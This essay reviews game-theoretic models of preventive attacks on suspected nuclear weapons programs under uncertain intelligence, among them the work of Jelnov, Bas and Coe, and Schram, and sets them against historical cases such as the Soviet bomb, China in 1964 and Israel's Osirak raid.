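Both states gain from better intelligence in the example. A suspected state that keeps its sites closed has an expected payoff of 0.105 when the watching state has no intelligence, 0.125 when reports are 80 percent accurate, and 0.145 when they are 90 percent accurate. The maximum is 0.15. Because the suspected state is indifferent between building and not building, its expected payoff is always that of a closed but innocent state, which is 0.15 minus 0.05 times the chance of a mistaken attack. Anything that helps the watching state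 recognize innocence therefore raises the payoff.

Jelnov and colleagues conclude that a suspected state might benefit from improving its enemy's intelligence, for example by leaking information. Leaks would help only if they made the reports more accurate whether or not the state went on to build. A state that leaked only reassuring facts would look just like a guilty state trying to appear innocent.

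Better intelligence benefits the watching state even when it doesn't prevent war, because more of the attacks hit real programs. An attack is worth 0.7 to the watching state if it hits a real program and 0.2 if it doesn't. Spaniel's observation that better intelligence is worth nothing until it is good enough to secure peace does not apply here, because in Debs and Monteiro's game an attack is worth the same to the watching state in both cases.

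Innocent states refuse inspection in this game for two reasons. Some find inspectors more damaging than an attack, so no threat will persuade them. Others would open their sites if the risk of a mistaken attack were high enough, but good intelligence keeps that risk too low. Jelnov and colleagues prove that however little an innocent state would lose by opening its sites, it will refuse if the intelligence is accurate enough. They apply this to Saddam Hussein, who did not fully cooperate with inspectors in 2003 although he lacked the weapons they were looking for.

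Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence that a state is building. When accuracy is 80 percent, 74 percent of suspected states are building, and a refusal raises the probability only to 82 percent. When accuracy is 90 percent, every state refuses, so a refusal provides no evidence.

### When the suspected state misjudges its rival's intelligence

Governments rarely know how good a rival's spies are. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models a case in which only the watching state knows how accurate its reports are. The suspected state knows only how likely each level of accuracy is, and the outcome depends on whether the expected accuracy is above or below the critical value.

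If the suspected state expects accurate reports, it seldom builds a bomb. The watching state then never attacks after a report of no bomb, and it attacks after a report of a bomb only if it knows its intelligence is good. If the suspected state expects poor reports, it often builds a bomb. The watching state then attacks after every report of a bomb, and when its intelligence is poor, it also attacks after reports of no bomb.

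The watching state does not need a mixed strategy in this version. It always knows what it wants to do, and its behavior looks unpredictable only because the suspected state cannot see how good its intelligence is. This makes the theory more plausible for governments that feel sure of their decisions. The sudden drop in building at the critical accuracy also disappears, because the building rate now changes gradually with the accuracy the suspected state expects.

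Strikes can become more likely when suspected states underestimate the accuracy of the watching state's intelligence. Suppose, with the payoffs of the earlier example, that a suspected state thinks every accuracy between 50 and 100 percent is equally likely. It therefore expects an accuracy of 75 percent, which is below the critical value, so 67 percent of the states that keep their sites closed will build. If the watching state's accuracy is really 90 percent, it will follow its reports and attack 64 percent of the closed states. It would have attacked only 18 percent if the suspected states had known its accuracy.

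This leaves both sides worse off. A closed state gets 0.115 on average instead of 0.145, and the watching state gets 0.75 instead of 0.89, even though only about 5 percent of its attacks are mistaken. A state with excellent intelligence therefore has a reason to let its rival know how good that intelligence is, although doing so may expose its sources.

The opposite error, overrating poor intelligence, can be harmless or even helpful. A suspected state that makes this error seldom builds, and the watching state, knowing that its reports are unreliable, ignores them. Biran and colleagues show that, depending on the payoffs, the suspected state may do better than if it had judged the intelligence correctly. In *Attacking a nuclear facility*, Ma and Biran (2023) conclude more generally that a higher estimate of accuracy makes both states less aggressive. They also find that more accurate spying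 no longer reliably benefits the suspected state. The benefit that Jelnov and colleagues found depends on both sides knowing how accurate the intelligence is.

A suspected state may also try to spoil the reports. Biran and colleagues give it a jamming technology that sometimes makes the reports no more accurate than a coin toss, and find that this leaves the state worse off. In their example, which uses different payoffs, a closed state has an expected payoff of 0.25 without jamming and 0.206 with jamming that works half the time. The watching state knows about the jamming, so it trusts reports of no bomb less. If its intelligence is less than 69 percent accurate, it attacks regardless of the report. This also hurts innocent states, so more of them open their sites.

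The suspected state would be better off if it could give up its jamming technology, but it can't prove that it has. *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2023) models a watching state that does not know whether its rival can jam. The more strongly it suspects jamming, the more readily it attacks, and neither side gains from the suspicion. But for any given level of suspicion, a state that can jam does at least as well as one that can't. If the watching state became sure that its rival had switched the technology off, the rival would want to switch it on again, which creates another commitment problem, over information rather than arms.

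### A state that wants to be attacked

All of these models assume that an innocent state would rather be left alone. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018) dropped that assumption in *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*. In their model, the suspected state may be an ordinary "deterrer" or a "provocateur" that wants to be attacked as long as it has no bomb. An unjustified attack could rally its people, win it sympathy abroad and make its enemy reluctant to strike again, leaving it freer to build a bomb later. They suggest that if the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites before the 2015 agreement and found no sign of a bomb, Iran would have gained support for lifting sanctions.

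In this version, an ordinary state loses nothing by opening its sites. If the watching state were sure it faced an ordinary state, there would be no bomb and no attack, because an innocent state would always open up and a refusal would prove guilt. This result no longer holds if the other state might be a provocateur, since provocateurs refuse inspection precisely because they are innocent.

In one of their examples, 14 percent of suspected states are provocateurs and the reports are 90 percent accurate. Peace is worth only 0.05 to an ordinary state, so nearly all the ordinary states build. The provocateurs never do. The watching state attacks after every report of a bomb and after half of its reports of no bomb, because a closed site probably belongs to an ordinary state that is hiding something. A provocateur therefore gets the attack it wants 55 percent of the time. In about 6 percent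 of all cases the watching state attacks an innocent country that its intelligence has correctly cleared. (The published figure is 7.2 percent, but the formulas give 6.3.)

In the 2017 model, attacks on states that intelligence has cleared stop once accuracy passes the critical value. Jelnov and colleagues argue that with provocateurs, these attacks can happen however good the intelligence is. This is correct only in the sense that, for every accuracy short of perfection, some payoffs and some share of provocateurs produce them. With the numbers in the example held fixed, the attacks stop once accuracy passes about 90.2 percent.

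If provocateurs are common enough, the effect reverses. The watching state expects a closed site to be bait, so it never attacks after a report of no bomb and often holds back after a report of a bomb. Ordinary states that place little value on peace exploit this restraint and always build. When the watching state knows it faces a provocateur, better intelligence still helps it but hurts the provocateur, which benefits both from attacks on its empty sites and from bombs that the spies miss.

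## Waiting or striking while a program advances in stages

In the games so far, a program that escapes attack always succeeds. Real programs take years and can stall at any step, so a state that is sure its rival is building a weapon still has to decide when to attack. Bas and Coe (2016) model this decision in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*. In their game, the watching state has little doubt that a program is running, but it usually cannot see how far it has advanced.

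### Two stages and a yearly choice

The program starts in an early stage. Each year the watching state either attacks, which ends the program for good, or offers a division of that year's prize. If peace holds, the suspected state can invest in the program. An early program then reaches the advanced stage with probability ε, and an advanced program produces a weapon with probability λ. A program can do both in one year, with probability ελ. Everyone learns immediately when the program produces a weapon, for example from a test explosion. If there is no weapon yet, the watching state learns the program's true stage with probability σ. Otherwise it gets a null report.

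Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 a year. The watching state would win a war 95 percent of the time today and 66.5 percent of the time once its rival has the weapon. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.05 a year from then on, and a payoff next year is worth 0.9 of the same payoff this year. A war today would leave the rival with nothing, so it accepts a share of zero while it works on the weapon. The watching state therefore gets 1 a year while the program is unfinished, 0.9 a year if it goes to war today, and 0.715 a year once the weapon exists.

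Putting off an attack for a year gains the watching state 0.10. If the weapon arrives during that year, the state loses 0.185 in every later year, which is worth about 1.67 today. If it knows that the program is advanced, it should therefore attack when the chance of a weapon in the coming year is above 0.10/1.67, or 6 percent. The general condition in Bas and Coe's model is

λ(S − C)δ / (1 − δ) > G,

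where S is the fall in the watching state's chance of winning a war, C is the yearly cost of war to both sides, δ is the value of next year's payoffs, and G is the gain from a year's delay. If this condition fails, the watching state never attacks at any stage, and the suspected state eventually gets its weapon. If it holds, the watching state attacks as soon as it has proof of an advanced program.

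The watching state has much less reason to attack an early program than an advanced one. With ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, an early program has only a 2 percent chance of producing a weapon in the coming year, against 10 percent for an advanced one. It therefore waits at first, even though it knows it will want to attack later.

### Why the suspected state keeps investing

Bas and Coe prove that the suspected state always invests in its program unless the two states have made a nonproliferation deal, even though reaching the advanced stage may provoke an attack. Without a deal, the watching state reacts to the program's stage and does not reward restraint. Pausing for a year only postpones the same gamble, and the watching state may attack in the meantime if it has gone too long without new information. The gamble is also fairly good. If the watching state attacks only on proof, a program that reaches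 the advanced stage has a probability of λ/(λ + σ − λσ) of succeeding before it is discovered, which is 36 percent when λ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2.

The proof assumes that the program costs nothing. Coe's 2012 dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, includes an earlier version of the model, written with Bas, and reports that adding a cost does not change the main results.

The suspected state does not need a mixed strategy here, and the watching state needs one in at most one period of each wait. The watching state knows its rival is arming, and its uncertainty comes from the difficulty of the engineering.

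### What a run of null reports means

Of 1,000 programs known to be at the early stage, with ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, 800 are still early after a year and 200 have moved past that stage. Of those 200, 20 have already produced a weapon and 180 are advanced. If the watching state has seen no weapon and received a null report, the chance that it faces an advanced program is 180 out of 980, or 18 percent. In the second year, another 144 programs become advanced and stay there, while 18 of the 180 already at that stage produce a weapon. That leaves 306 advanced programs and 640 early ones, so the estimate rises to 32 percent.

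In general, the share of programs that are still early after i null reports is (1 − ε)^i. The share that are advanced but have not yet produced a weapon is

A = ε(1 − ε)^(i−1)(1 − λ) + ε(1 − ε)^(i−2)(1 − λ)² + … + ε(1 − λ)^i.

The estimated probability that a program has advanced to the later stage is A/((1 − ε)^i + A), where i is the number of years since it was last known to be at the early stage and ε is the chance that it advances in any one year. A is the probability that the program has advanced but not yet produced a weapon, summed over the years in which it could have advanced. A report that the program is still early resets i to zero.

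The quality of the watching state's intelligence, σ, does not appear in the formula because a null report is equally likely at both stages. This assumption is debatable. If a large enrichment plant were easier to find than a laboratory, a null report would be more reassuring than the formula implies.

The table compares this program with one whose first step is harder and second step easier.

| Null reports in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Eventually |
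|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an advanced program (ε = 0.2, λ = 0.1) | 18% | 32% | 43% | 52% | 80% | 100% |
| Chance of an advanced program (ε = 0.1, λ = 0.2) | 8% | 14% | 19% | 23% | 36% | 44% |
| Chance of a weapon in the coming year (either program) | 3.5% | 4.6% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 8.4% | 10% |

In the first case the watching state becomes almost certain that the program is advanced, because programs pass the first hurdle easily and then get stuck at the second. In the second case its estimate levels off at ε(1 − λ)/(λ(1 − ε)), or 44 percent. An advanced program would probably have produced a weapon by now, so the lack of one suggests that the program is still early.

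If the watching state attacks once it thinks a program is more likely advanced than not, it will attack the first program after four null reports, even though it has learned nothing about that program. It will never attack the second program if it receives only null reports.

### Where the threshold comes from

The 50 percent threshold is only an illustration. In the model, the threshold depends on the payoffs and the program, and it can differ greatly between two programs that look equally dangerous, as the bottom row of the table shows. Both programs face the same two hurdles in opposite order, so they are equally likely to produce a weapon by any given date. A watching state that expected never to learn the stage would care only about that risk. With the payoffs above, it would attack either program after four null reports, when the risk passes 6 percent. By then the chance that the program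 is advanced is 52 percent in the first case but only 23 percent in the second. A lower chance is enough to justify an attack in the second case because an advanced program there is twice as likely to succeed in any year.

A state that might learn the program's stage waits longer, since a report that the program is still early would let it safely put off the war. If σ is 0.2, it attacks the first program after five null reports and the second after seven. The second program is more likely to be early, so such a report is more likely.

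A lack of news about a program can lead to war unless the weapon matters less to the watching state. If that state were willing to accept a 12 percent yearly risk, it would attack the second program only with proof that the program was advanced, and it would tolerate the first program even with such proof.

This analysis assumes that the watching state knows ε and λ, although a state often has little basis for estimating how hard each step will be for its rival. It also assumes that reports of a program's stage are always accurate. Coe argues that false reports would change the details but not the pattern. The watching state might wait for several alarming reports before attacking, and a single reassuring report would only partly calm it. It would also attack early programs more often. Having more than two stages would similarly complicate its estimates.

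### How much depends on luck

In Bas and Coe's model, two identical programs watched by the same state can end quite differently. With ε = 0.2, λ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, and the payoffs above, the results are:

- 20 percent of programs produce a weapon before any attack.
- 36 percent end in an attack after the watching state gets proof that they are advanced.
- 26 percent end in an attack after five null reports and are in fact advanced.
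- 18 percent end in an attack after five null reports but are still at the early stage.

One program in fifty produces a weapon in its first year, completely surprising a watching state that had good reason to wait. Waiting was still the right decision, because attacking every early program would have left the state worse off than accepting an occasional surprise.

Crises can also come and go without any change in either side's aims. Suspicion builds with each null report until war seems close, but then a report shows that the program is still at an early stage. The watching state stands down, and suspicion starts building again. In the example, about 40 percent of programs produce at least one such reprieve. To outsiders, the government might seem to keep changing its mind.

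Bas and Coe describe attacks on early programs as mistaken wars, but the mistake is smaller than in the earlier games because the suspected state is building the weapon and the watching state is wrong only about how soon it needs to act. "Premature" is a better word, since attacking later would have avoided years of war losses and the program might have failed in the meantime.

Much of the difference between cases may therefore come from chance, although Bas and Coe find in the history of nuclear programs that estimates of progress help explain when states attack. The outcome of a single case is poor evidence of whether the policy was wise.

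### Why slowing a program can help it succeed

One might expect better monitoring to make a weapon less likely. It can do the opposite, as the same example shows for different values of σ:

| Chance each year of learning the stage (σ) | Null reports before an attack | Weapon succeeds | War | Premature war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 15% | 85% | 41% |
| 20% | 5 | 20% | 80% | 18% |
| 60% | 8 | 16% | 84% | under 0.1% |
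| 100% | none needed | 10% | 90% | 0% |

Better monitoring exposes advanced programs, which the watching state then attacks. But each time monitoring shows that a program is still at an early stage, the suspected state gets more years to work. Better monitoring also makes the watching state more patient, because it expects new information soon. When monitoring is poor to begin with, these two effects can outweigh the first. Monitoring is probably that poor in practice, since Coe thought it implausible that US intelligence would get definitive information about a program's stage more than once every two years, or less than once every ten.

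The watching state in the model makes the best use of what it knows, so *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, in Chicago Policy Review, is misleading when it explains the effect as complacency. The state is better off with σ at 20 percent than at zero, despite the greater risk that its rival gets a weapon, because it fights fewer premature wars and fights the others later.

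Slowing the program down can have a similar result. Suppose the watching state never learns the stage, and export controls cut λ from 10 to 7 percent. The yearly risk of a weapon then takes ten years instead of four to pass 6 percent. Because the watching state waits that long to attack, the program's chance of succeeding first rises from 15 to 35 percent. Premature wars fall from 41 to 11 percent. A cut to 9.8 percent would be too small to change the date of the attack, so it would slightly reduce the program's chance of success.

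The same happens if missile defenses make the weapon less harmful. With the original program, if defenses cut the watching state's yearly loss from 0.185 to 0.15, the state waits seven years and the chance of success rises to 31 percent.

These results don't make delay a bad policy for the watching state. It could still attack after four years, and it waits because the slower program worries it less. The results are a problem mainly for governments that want to keep the number of nuclear states down, however many wars that takes. They also don't hold in every case. Bas and Coe prove some of them but rely on simulations for the claim that the change in the watching state's patience usually outweighs the direct effect. In a few cases, a faster second stage makes the watching state wait longer, because the absence of a weapon is then more reassuring.

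### Attacks that fall short of war

In Bas and Coe's model, the state watching a rival's program can only wait or fight a war that settles the dispute. Real states also sabotage equipment, bomb single buildings and arm their rival's enemies. In *Hassling*, Schram (2021) gives that name to limited attacks that weaken a rising state, and finds that they can prevent a preventive war.

In the example, the watching state knows that the program is advanced and has a 10 percent chance of success each year, so it prefers war to waiting. If it can halve that chance with a sabotage campaign, the expected loss from a year's delay falls from 0.167 to 0.083, which is less than the 0.10 that the delay gains. The watching state will then choose sabotage over war as long as the campaign reduces its payoff by less than about 0.017 a year. The suspected state also prefers a damaged program to a war that would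 leave it with nothing. This kind of sabotage does not stop the weapon, but at 5 percent a year the program takes 20 years on average to succeed, and the watching state accepts the eventual loss because it is far enough away.

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) leaves out limited attacks on the ground that states would choose them over war only when they were more cost-effective, and would do so for the same underlying reasons. This is fair when explaining why states fight, but the omission matters more when predicting the outcome, because a war in these models ends the program, while a limited attack leaves the rival free to rebuild.

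Limited fighting might also prevent a larger war without weakening the rival. *Hassling as Money Burning* argues that the declining state has less to gain from starting a larger war if minor hostilities are likely to continue afterward, because they would reduce the value of winning.

Being good at limited attacks can still backfire. In Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* (2020), the suspected state chooses how much to invest, and its rival sees the investment. The suspected state does not know how well its rival can carry out limited attacks, so it cannot be sure how much it can build before it provokes a war. If the rival is known to be good at such attacks, the suspected state may expect bombing rather than invasion and build more. The rival's response may also become easier to predict, which lets the suspected state invest right up to the point where war would begin. A state might therefore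 benefit from turning down a better way of striking, even if it were free.

Schram applies this to Iraq. In 1998 the United States answered Iraq's refusal of weapons inspectors with four days of bombing, and Saddam Hussein may have expected a similar response in 2003. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on what he believed would provoke an invasion. Jelnov and colleagues offer a simpler alternative, that inspections harmed him.

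Schram and Yoder are more optimistic in *Putting Yourself Out There*. In their model, the declining state can choose any response from doing nothing to full-scale war, and the rising state's intentions are hidden. A rising state with no hostile aims can show this by limiting its gains, and war does not occur. Schram and Yoder therefore dispute the view that states often fight mistaken preventive wars against harmless rivals. Their result is less useful for a secret program, because a state cannot build trust through restraint that nobody can see.

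### When future power is uncertain

In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, everyone knows how much the weapon will change the balance of power, and only one state is trying to get it. In their 2012 model, either state may acquire a new military technology by chance, and neither chooses whether to seek it. A state that already has the technology attacks only if the expected shift in power is large and likely to come soon. If the chance of a shift grows over time, that state may put off war until its rival is close to getting the technology, and a lucky rival may surprise it by succeeding before it attacks.

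War can also break out before either state has the technology, because one state expects to lose from its spread or fears that whichever state gets it first will attack the other. In Fearon's model, power shifts in only one direction, so the declining state fears a bad peace rather than a future attack. When power can shift either way, fear of a later war can be a reason to fight now.

Bas and Coe's main example outside the nuclear age is the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. Northern Maori tribes got firearms first, from European ships, and attacked southern tribes that had none. The fighting lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter through deaths and displacement. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes attacked because they expected their advantage to disappear as European trade spread. The timing is consistent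 with this explanation, but also with the northern tribes simply wanting land and captives and finding their neighbors easy to defeat.

In the 2012 model, a state has reason to hide its progress even when its rival knows about the program. A rival that can see the progress can attack just before the program succeeds, but otherwise it has to guess when to attack. Secrecy also beats openness in the earlier example, where the program has a 15 percent chance of success under complete secrecy and a 10 percent chance under complete openness. But the suspected state does better still there when its rival gets an occasional true report, because some of those reports lead the rival to wait.

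Bas and Coe expect less war when states do not know what the next technology will be, because most new weapons change the balance of power only a little. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub (2017) also find that uncertainty reduces war. States have to estimate shifts in power from past and present capabilities, though standard models assume that they can foresee them. When Bas and Schub add these estimates to a model of war, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. A sudden advantage is less dangerous when neither side can be sure that it will last. Their tests on past power shifts and wars support the model.

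States still appear to respond to expected shifts in power. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimated states' future power and found that a state was more likely to be attacked when its expected chance of winning a future war rose. This finding is compatible with the earlier one if expected shifts cause wars but states give them less weight because they are uncertain.

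The peaceful view is harder to defend when a weapons program is hidden. A state may know fairly well how a nuclear weapon would change the balance of power but not know when its rival will have one. In the earlier example, a watching state that never learns the program's stage goes to war 85 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for one that always knows it. Uncertainty makes war slightly less likely in that example, but almost half of the wars that happen are premature.

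## What states did about nuclear programs they could not see

Since 1941, states have bombed rivals' nuclear facilities more than a dozen times and have seriously planned other attacks. These decisions are the best evidence of how governments act when they know only part of what a rival is doing. But there are few of them, and many of the attacks took place during wars that had begun for other reasons.

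### Who attacks whom

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted a plan as serious if a leader or cabinet-level official authorized force, asked another country for help, or argued for a strike in private. In their statistical analysis, an attack or a plan was more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the suspected state had a highly autocratic government, or if the two states' foreign policy interests differed widely.

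Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate the effect of past violent conflict at 2.845, with a standard error of about 1. A positive number means conflict makes an attack or a plan for one more likely. If conflict had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong about one time in 200. The 95 percent range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Fox and colleagues later obtained the same figures from the original data, which rules out a computational error but adds no new cases.

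According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a country that was not a democracy, although democracies including Australia, Britain, France and India also built or considered building the bomb. Fuhrmann also writes that Israel left Algeria's reactors alone, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's uranium plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant in the 1970s, and Washington declined.

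Contrary to what the models predict, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds states back. Yet Fuhrmann's own cases suggest that it sometimes does. Indian officials worried about condemnation over Kahuta, and American officials thought the consequences of attacking China and North Korea would be too severe. A likely explanation is that a government starts planning when the threat looks large and considers the consequences when it decides whether to carry out the plan. Treating plans and attacks as the same outcome would hide much of the effect of these fears.

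The United States and Israel made different decisions about the reactor that Syria was secretly building at al Kibar. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. US intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it belonged to a weapons program. Israel, which had more to lose from a Syrian bomb, destroyed the reactor that September. The strike threshold predicts this difference when two states have similar evidence but different stakes.

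### How close the program was

Rivalry and regime type change slowly, so they can't explain why a state attacks in one year rather than another. Bas and Coe argue that a program's progress and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most of what happens between a state seeking the bomb and a state that might attack it.

Bas and Coe built on Fuhrmann and Kreps's data on attacks and on US intelligence estimates compiled by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount. They treated a program as nearing success if the earliest likely date in the estimate was no more than four years away. Chicago Policy Review reports the results for 219 peacetime and wartime cases. In the peacetime data, the chance of a preventive attack was about 6 percent when analysts thought a program was nearing success and 1.9 percent when they thought it was further away. States were also more than 14 times as likely to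 seriously consider an attack in the first group.

The second result is stronger. There have been at most a few dozen nuclear programs, so the 219 cases must count the same programs in many different years. Even if all 219 had been close to success, 6 percent would be only 13 attacks, and a few different coding decisions could change the comparison.

Bas and Coe left out the US and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 because those attacks punished Iraq for defying inspectors and hit facilities known to be inactive. They assumed that the United States seriously considered attacking Libya in 2003, although the records are still secret. They had only US estimates, so they generally used those to represent what Israel and other possible attackers believed. They report that dropping their assumptions about Libya and Iran does not change the results in any important way.

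Two of the clearest preventive strikes, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, do not fit the pattern. Bas and Coe class both programs as early-stage because neither country had finished the reactor it needed. According to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, states have aimed such attacks at enemies suspected of developing a nuclear option, not at those on the threshold of a weapon. By its count, there had arguably been only three attacks aimed specifically at nuclear facilities up to that time: the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, which supplied material for Germany's reactor research, and the two Israeli strikes.

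These findings are compatible if states respond both to the date when the weapon will be ready and to the date when a strike will stop working, which can come years earlier. Israel hit both reactors before they began operating. Bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over the surrounding area, and the Israeli government gave this as a reason for attacking Iraq's reactor when it did. In Bas and Coe's model, an attack always works, however late it comes, so only the date when the weapon will be ready matters.

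Sobek, Foster and Robison found a similar pattern in armed conflict more generally. They expected that because a weapons program shifts the bargaining position of surrounding states slowly, other states would have time to settle old disputes by force before it succeeded. Their comparison across countries confirmed this. Many of the disputes they studied had nothing to do with bombing a nuclear site, so the study supports the general idea of preventive war better than it supports any particular account of the role of intelligence.

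### How often the estimates were wrong

All of this assumes that governments have useful estimates. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of the study that Montgomery and Mount published in 2014, concluded that American analysts overestimated the progress of some programs and underestimated that of others. The main cases show how large the errors could be.

| Program | What US officials or analysts expected | What happened |
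|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945 | A bomb most probably in 1953 | First test in 1949 |
| India, 1972 | No plans for a weapon, no evidence of a planned test | Test in 1974, already in preparation |
| Iraq, before the 1991 war | A smaller program | Major facilities that US planners did not know about |
| Iraq, 2002 | A nuclear weapon probably within the decade | No active program |
| Iran, 2003 to early 2005 | A weapon possible within four years | No weapon, and a later estimate of 2010 at the earliest |
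| North Korea, 2017 | At least four years before a missile could reach a US city | Tests of intercontinental missiles the same year |

The North Korean estimate comes from a New York Times report about what officials had told President Trump. Good Authority discussed the report in an article on the history of such errors.

These errors include both underestimates and overestimates, and some of them are connected. After the 1991 war, inspectors found that Iraq had come much closer to a bomb than analysts had thought. The agencies that had missed this program then had reason to distrust a lack of evidence, and in 2002 they reported a program that did not exist. A model that gives each report a fixed chance of being right cannot represent this dependence between errors.

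US assessments of nuclear programs may also have improved over time, and the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* tests several possible explanations. If they have, the Soviet and Indian failures are poor guides to what an intelligence service can do today. Assessments depend on attention as well as skill, and Bas and Coe note Montgomery and Mount's finding that the United States generally pays less attention to the programs of friendlier states.

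### Attacks that left no trace

The historical record is weakest on deterrence, which matters most in the models. If a threat of attack works, the suspected state never starts a program, and historians have no event to count. The known programs are therefore those that the threat failed to prevent. A low rate of attacks on them could mean that threats of attack are empty, or that they are so effective that only states in little danger of attack go ahead.

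Libya might belong in either group. In December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, it agreed to give up its nuclear program. Muammar Gaddafi may have feared that he was next. But Libya had been trying to get sanctions lifted for years and had begun talks with Britain and the United States before the invasion, so it is unclear how much the fear of invasion contributed.

The motives for an attack are also hard to separate. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power plant at Bushehr during their war in the 1980s, as part of a campaign against economic and industrial targets. Excluding such attacks shrinks an already small sample. Bas and Coe also split some programs into several episodes where strikes or revolutions forced a country to start again. The split makes sense for their model, but three episodes from Iraq are not three independent tests. The individual cases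 are therefore worth examining for what the people involved knew and why they acted.

### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1949

American leaders were sure the Soviet Union would try to build a bomb, but they disagreed about how long it would take. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date; Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, expected it to take 20 years; and President Harry Truman thought the Soviets would "never" succeed. The first Soviet test came in August 1949.

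Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarizes the historian Vince Houghton's explanation of why American intelligence did so much better against the Nazi nuclear program than against the Soviet one. Groves controlled the whole intelligence effort against the German program, while no one had comparable control over the work on the Soviet program. Geography must have mattered too, because Allied armies could search German laboratories as they advanced, but the Soviet interior was closed, and American U-2 spy planes did not fly over it until 1956.

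Knowing that a program exists is of limited use to an attacker who does not know where it is. In the earlier two-period example, a strike with less than an even chance of destroying the program is not worth launching, even if the watching state is certain that the program exists. The United States was probably in this position with the Soviet program. It also had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948, and a war would have exposed Western Europe to a much larger Soviet army.

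Washington's belief that it had plenty of time gave it another reason to wait. The case is therefore a good example of the surprise success that Bas and Coe describe, but a weaker test of their model, because the United States might not have attacked even with an accurate estimate.

American interest in striking first continued after the Soviet test. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Rewards of Being Wrong*, after the Korean War began in 1950, the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, expected a Soviet attack within eight months, and he and others talked of launching a nuclear attack before it came. The United States chose a huge military buildup instead, an option that most of the models leave out. A state that can offset a rival's new weapon by arming itself loses less from that weapon, so it has less reason to fight.

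### China, 1964

Satellites let the United States see much more of China's program. The prospect of a Chinese bomb deeply worried President John F. Kennedy. Fuhrmann lists the options Kennedy's government discussed, including sending saboteurs from Taiwan and using small nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities. In 1963 American officials also sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, without success.

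In September 1964, Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, decided against an unprovoked attack. Analysts had told him the month before that China's test site would be ready within about two months. They still doubted that China would test a bomb before the end of the year, because they expected it to use plutonium and did not think it had enough. China tested a uranium bomb on October 16, slightly earlier than the analysts had expected, but Johnson had known that a test was close when he decided not to attack.

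Under the model, the United States would have held back because a war would hurt it more than a Chinese bomb would (C was larger than E). The absence of an attack would be weak evidence for this on its own, but there is also evidence from before the decision. In the spring of 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the real balance of power in Asia, since the United States would remain far stronger. He also warned that American intelligence might not have found all the important sites.

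Kennedy had thought the same program was far more dangerous. In the models, the effect of a weapon is a number that both states know, but here it was a matter of judgment, and officials in the same government disagreed. To predict whether it will be attacked, a suspected state must therefore guess which officials will prevail, and a change of president can change the outcome.

China remained at risk of attack after it had the bomb. In 1969, during fighting on their border, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites. In Bas and Coe's model, the watching state stops considering an attack once the weapon exists. This is too simple for the years when a new arsenal is small and an enemy might hope to destroy it.

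### Osirak, 1981

Israel knew about the Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, but could not observe how Saddam Hussein meant to use it. France had supplied the reactor for research, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, was inspecting it. But a research reactor can also produce plutonium for a bomb, as India had shown with one that Canada supplied.

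Israel had been considering a strike on Iraq's Osiraq reactor since at least 1977, when it suggested a joint operation to Iran. It also used diplomatic pressure to delay the project, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, an American thesis on the raid. Iran attacked the reactor by itself in September 1980, at the start of its war with Iraq, but did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on June 7, 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them to cause "another Holocaust".

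Defenders of the Osirak raid point out that Iraq never got a bomb. Fuhrmann advises great caution about future strikes but accepts there is evidence that past strikes delayed their targets' programs. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a weapon, and that France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had been caught misusing it.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied the program using Iraqi sources, argues that the raid made matters worse. In her account, Iraq before 1981 was drifting toward the ability to build a weapon but had no organized program to build one. After the raid, Saddam secretly ordered such a program, which relied on enriching uranium and so needed no large reactor that foreigners could watch. By 1991 Iraq was so close to a weapon that Bas and Coe assume it would have built one if not for the Gulf War.

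The critics are more convincing about what Iraq did next, but they probably trust inspections too much. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to build a bomb from IAEA-inspected fuel at its remaining research reactors. A regime willing to do that might also have taken plutonium from Osirak. The raid most likely closed one route to the bomb and made Saddam more determined to find another.

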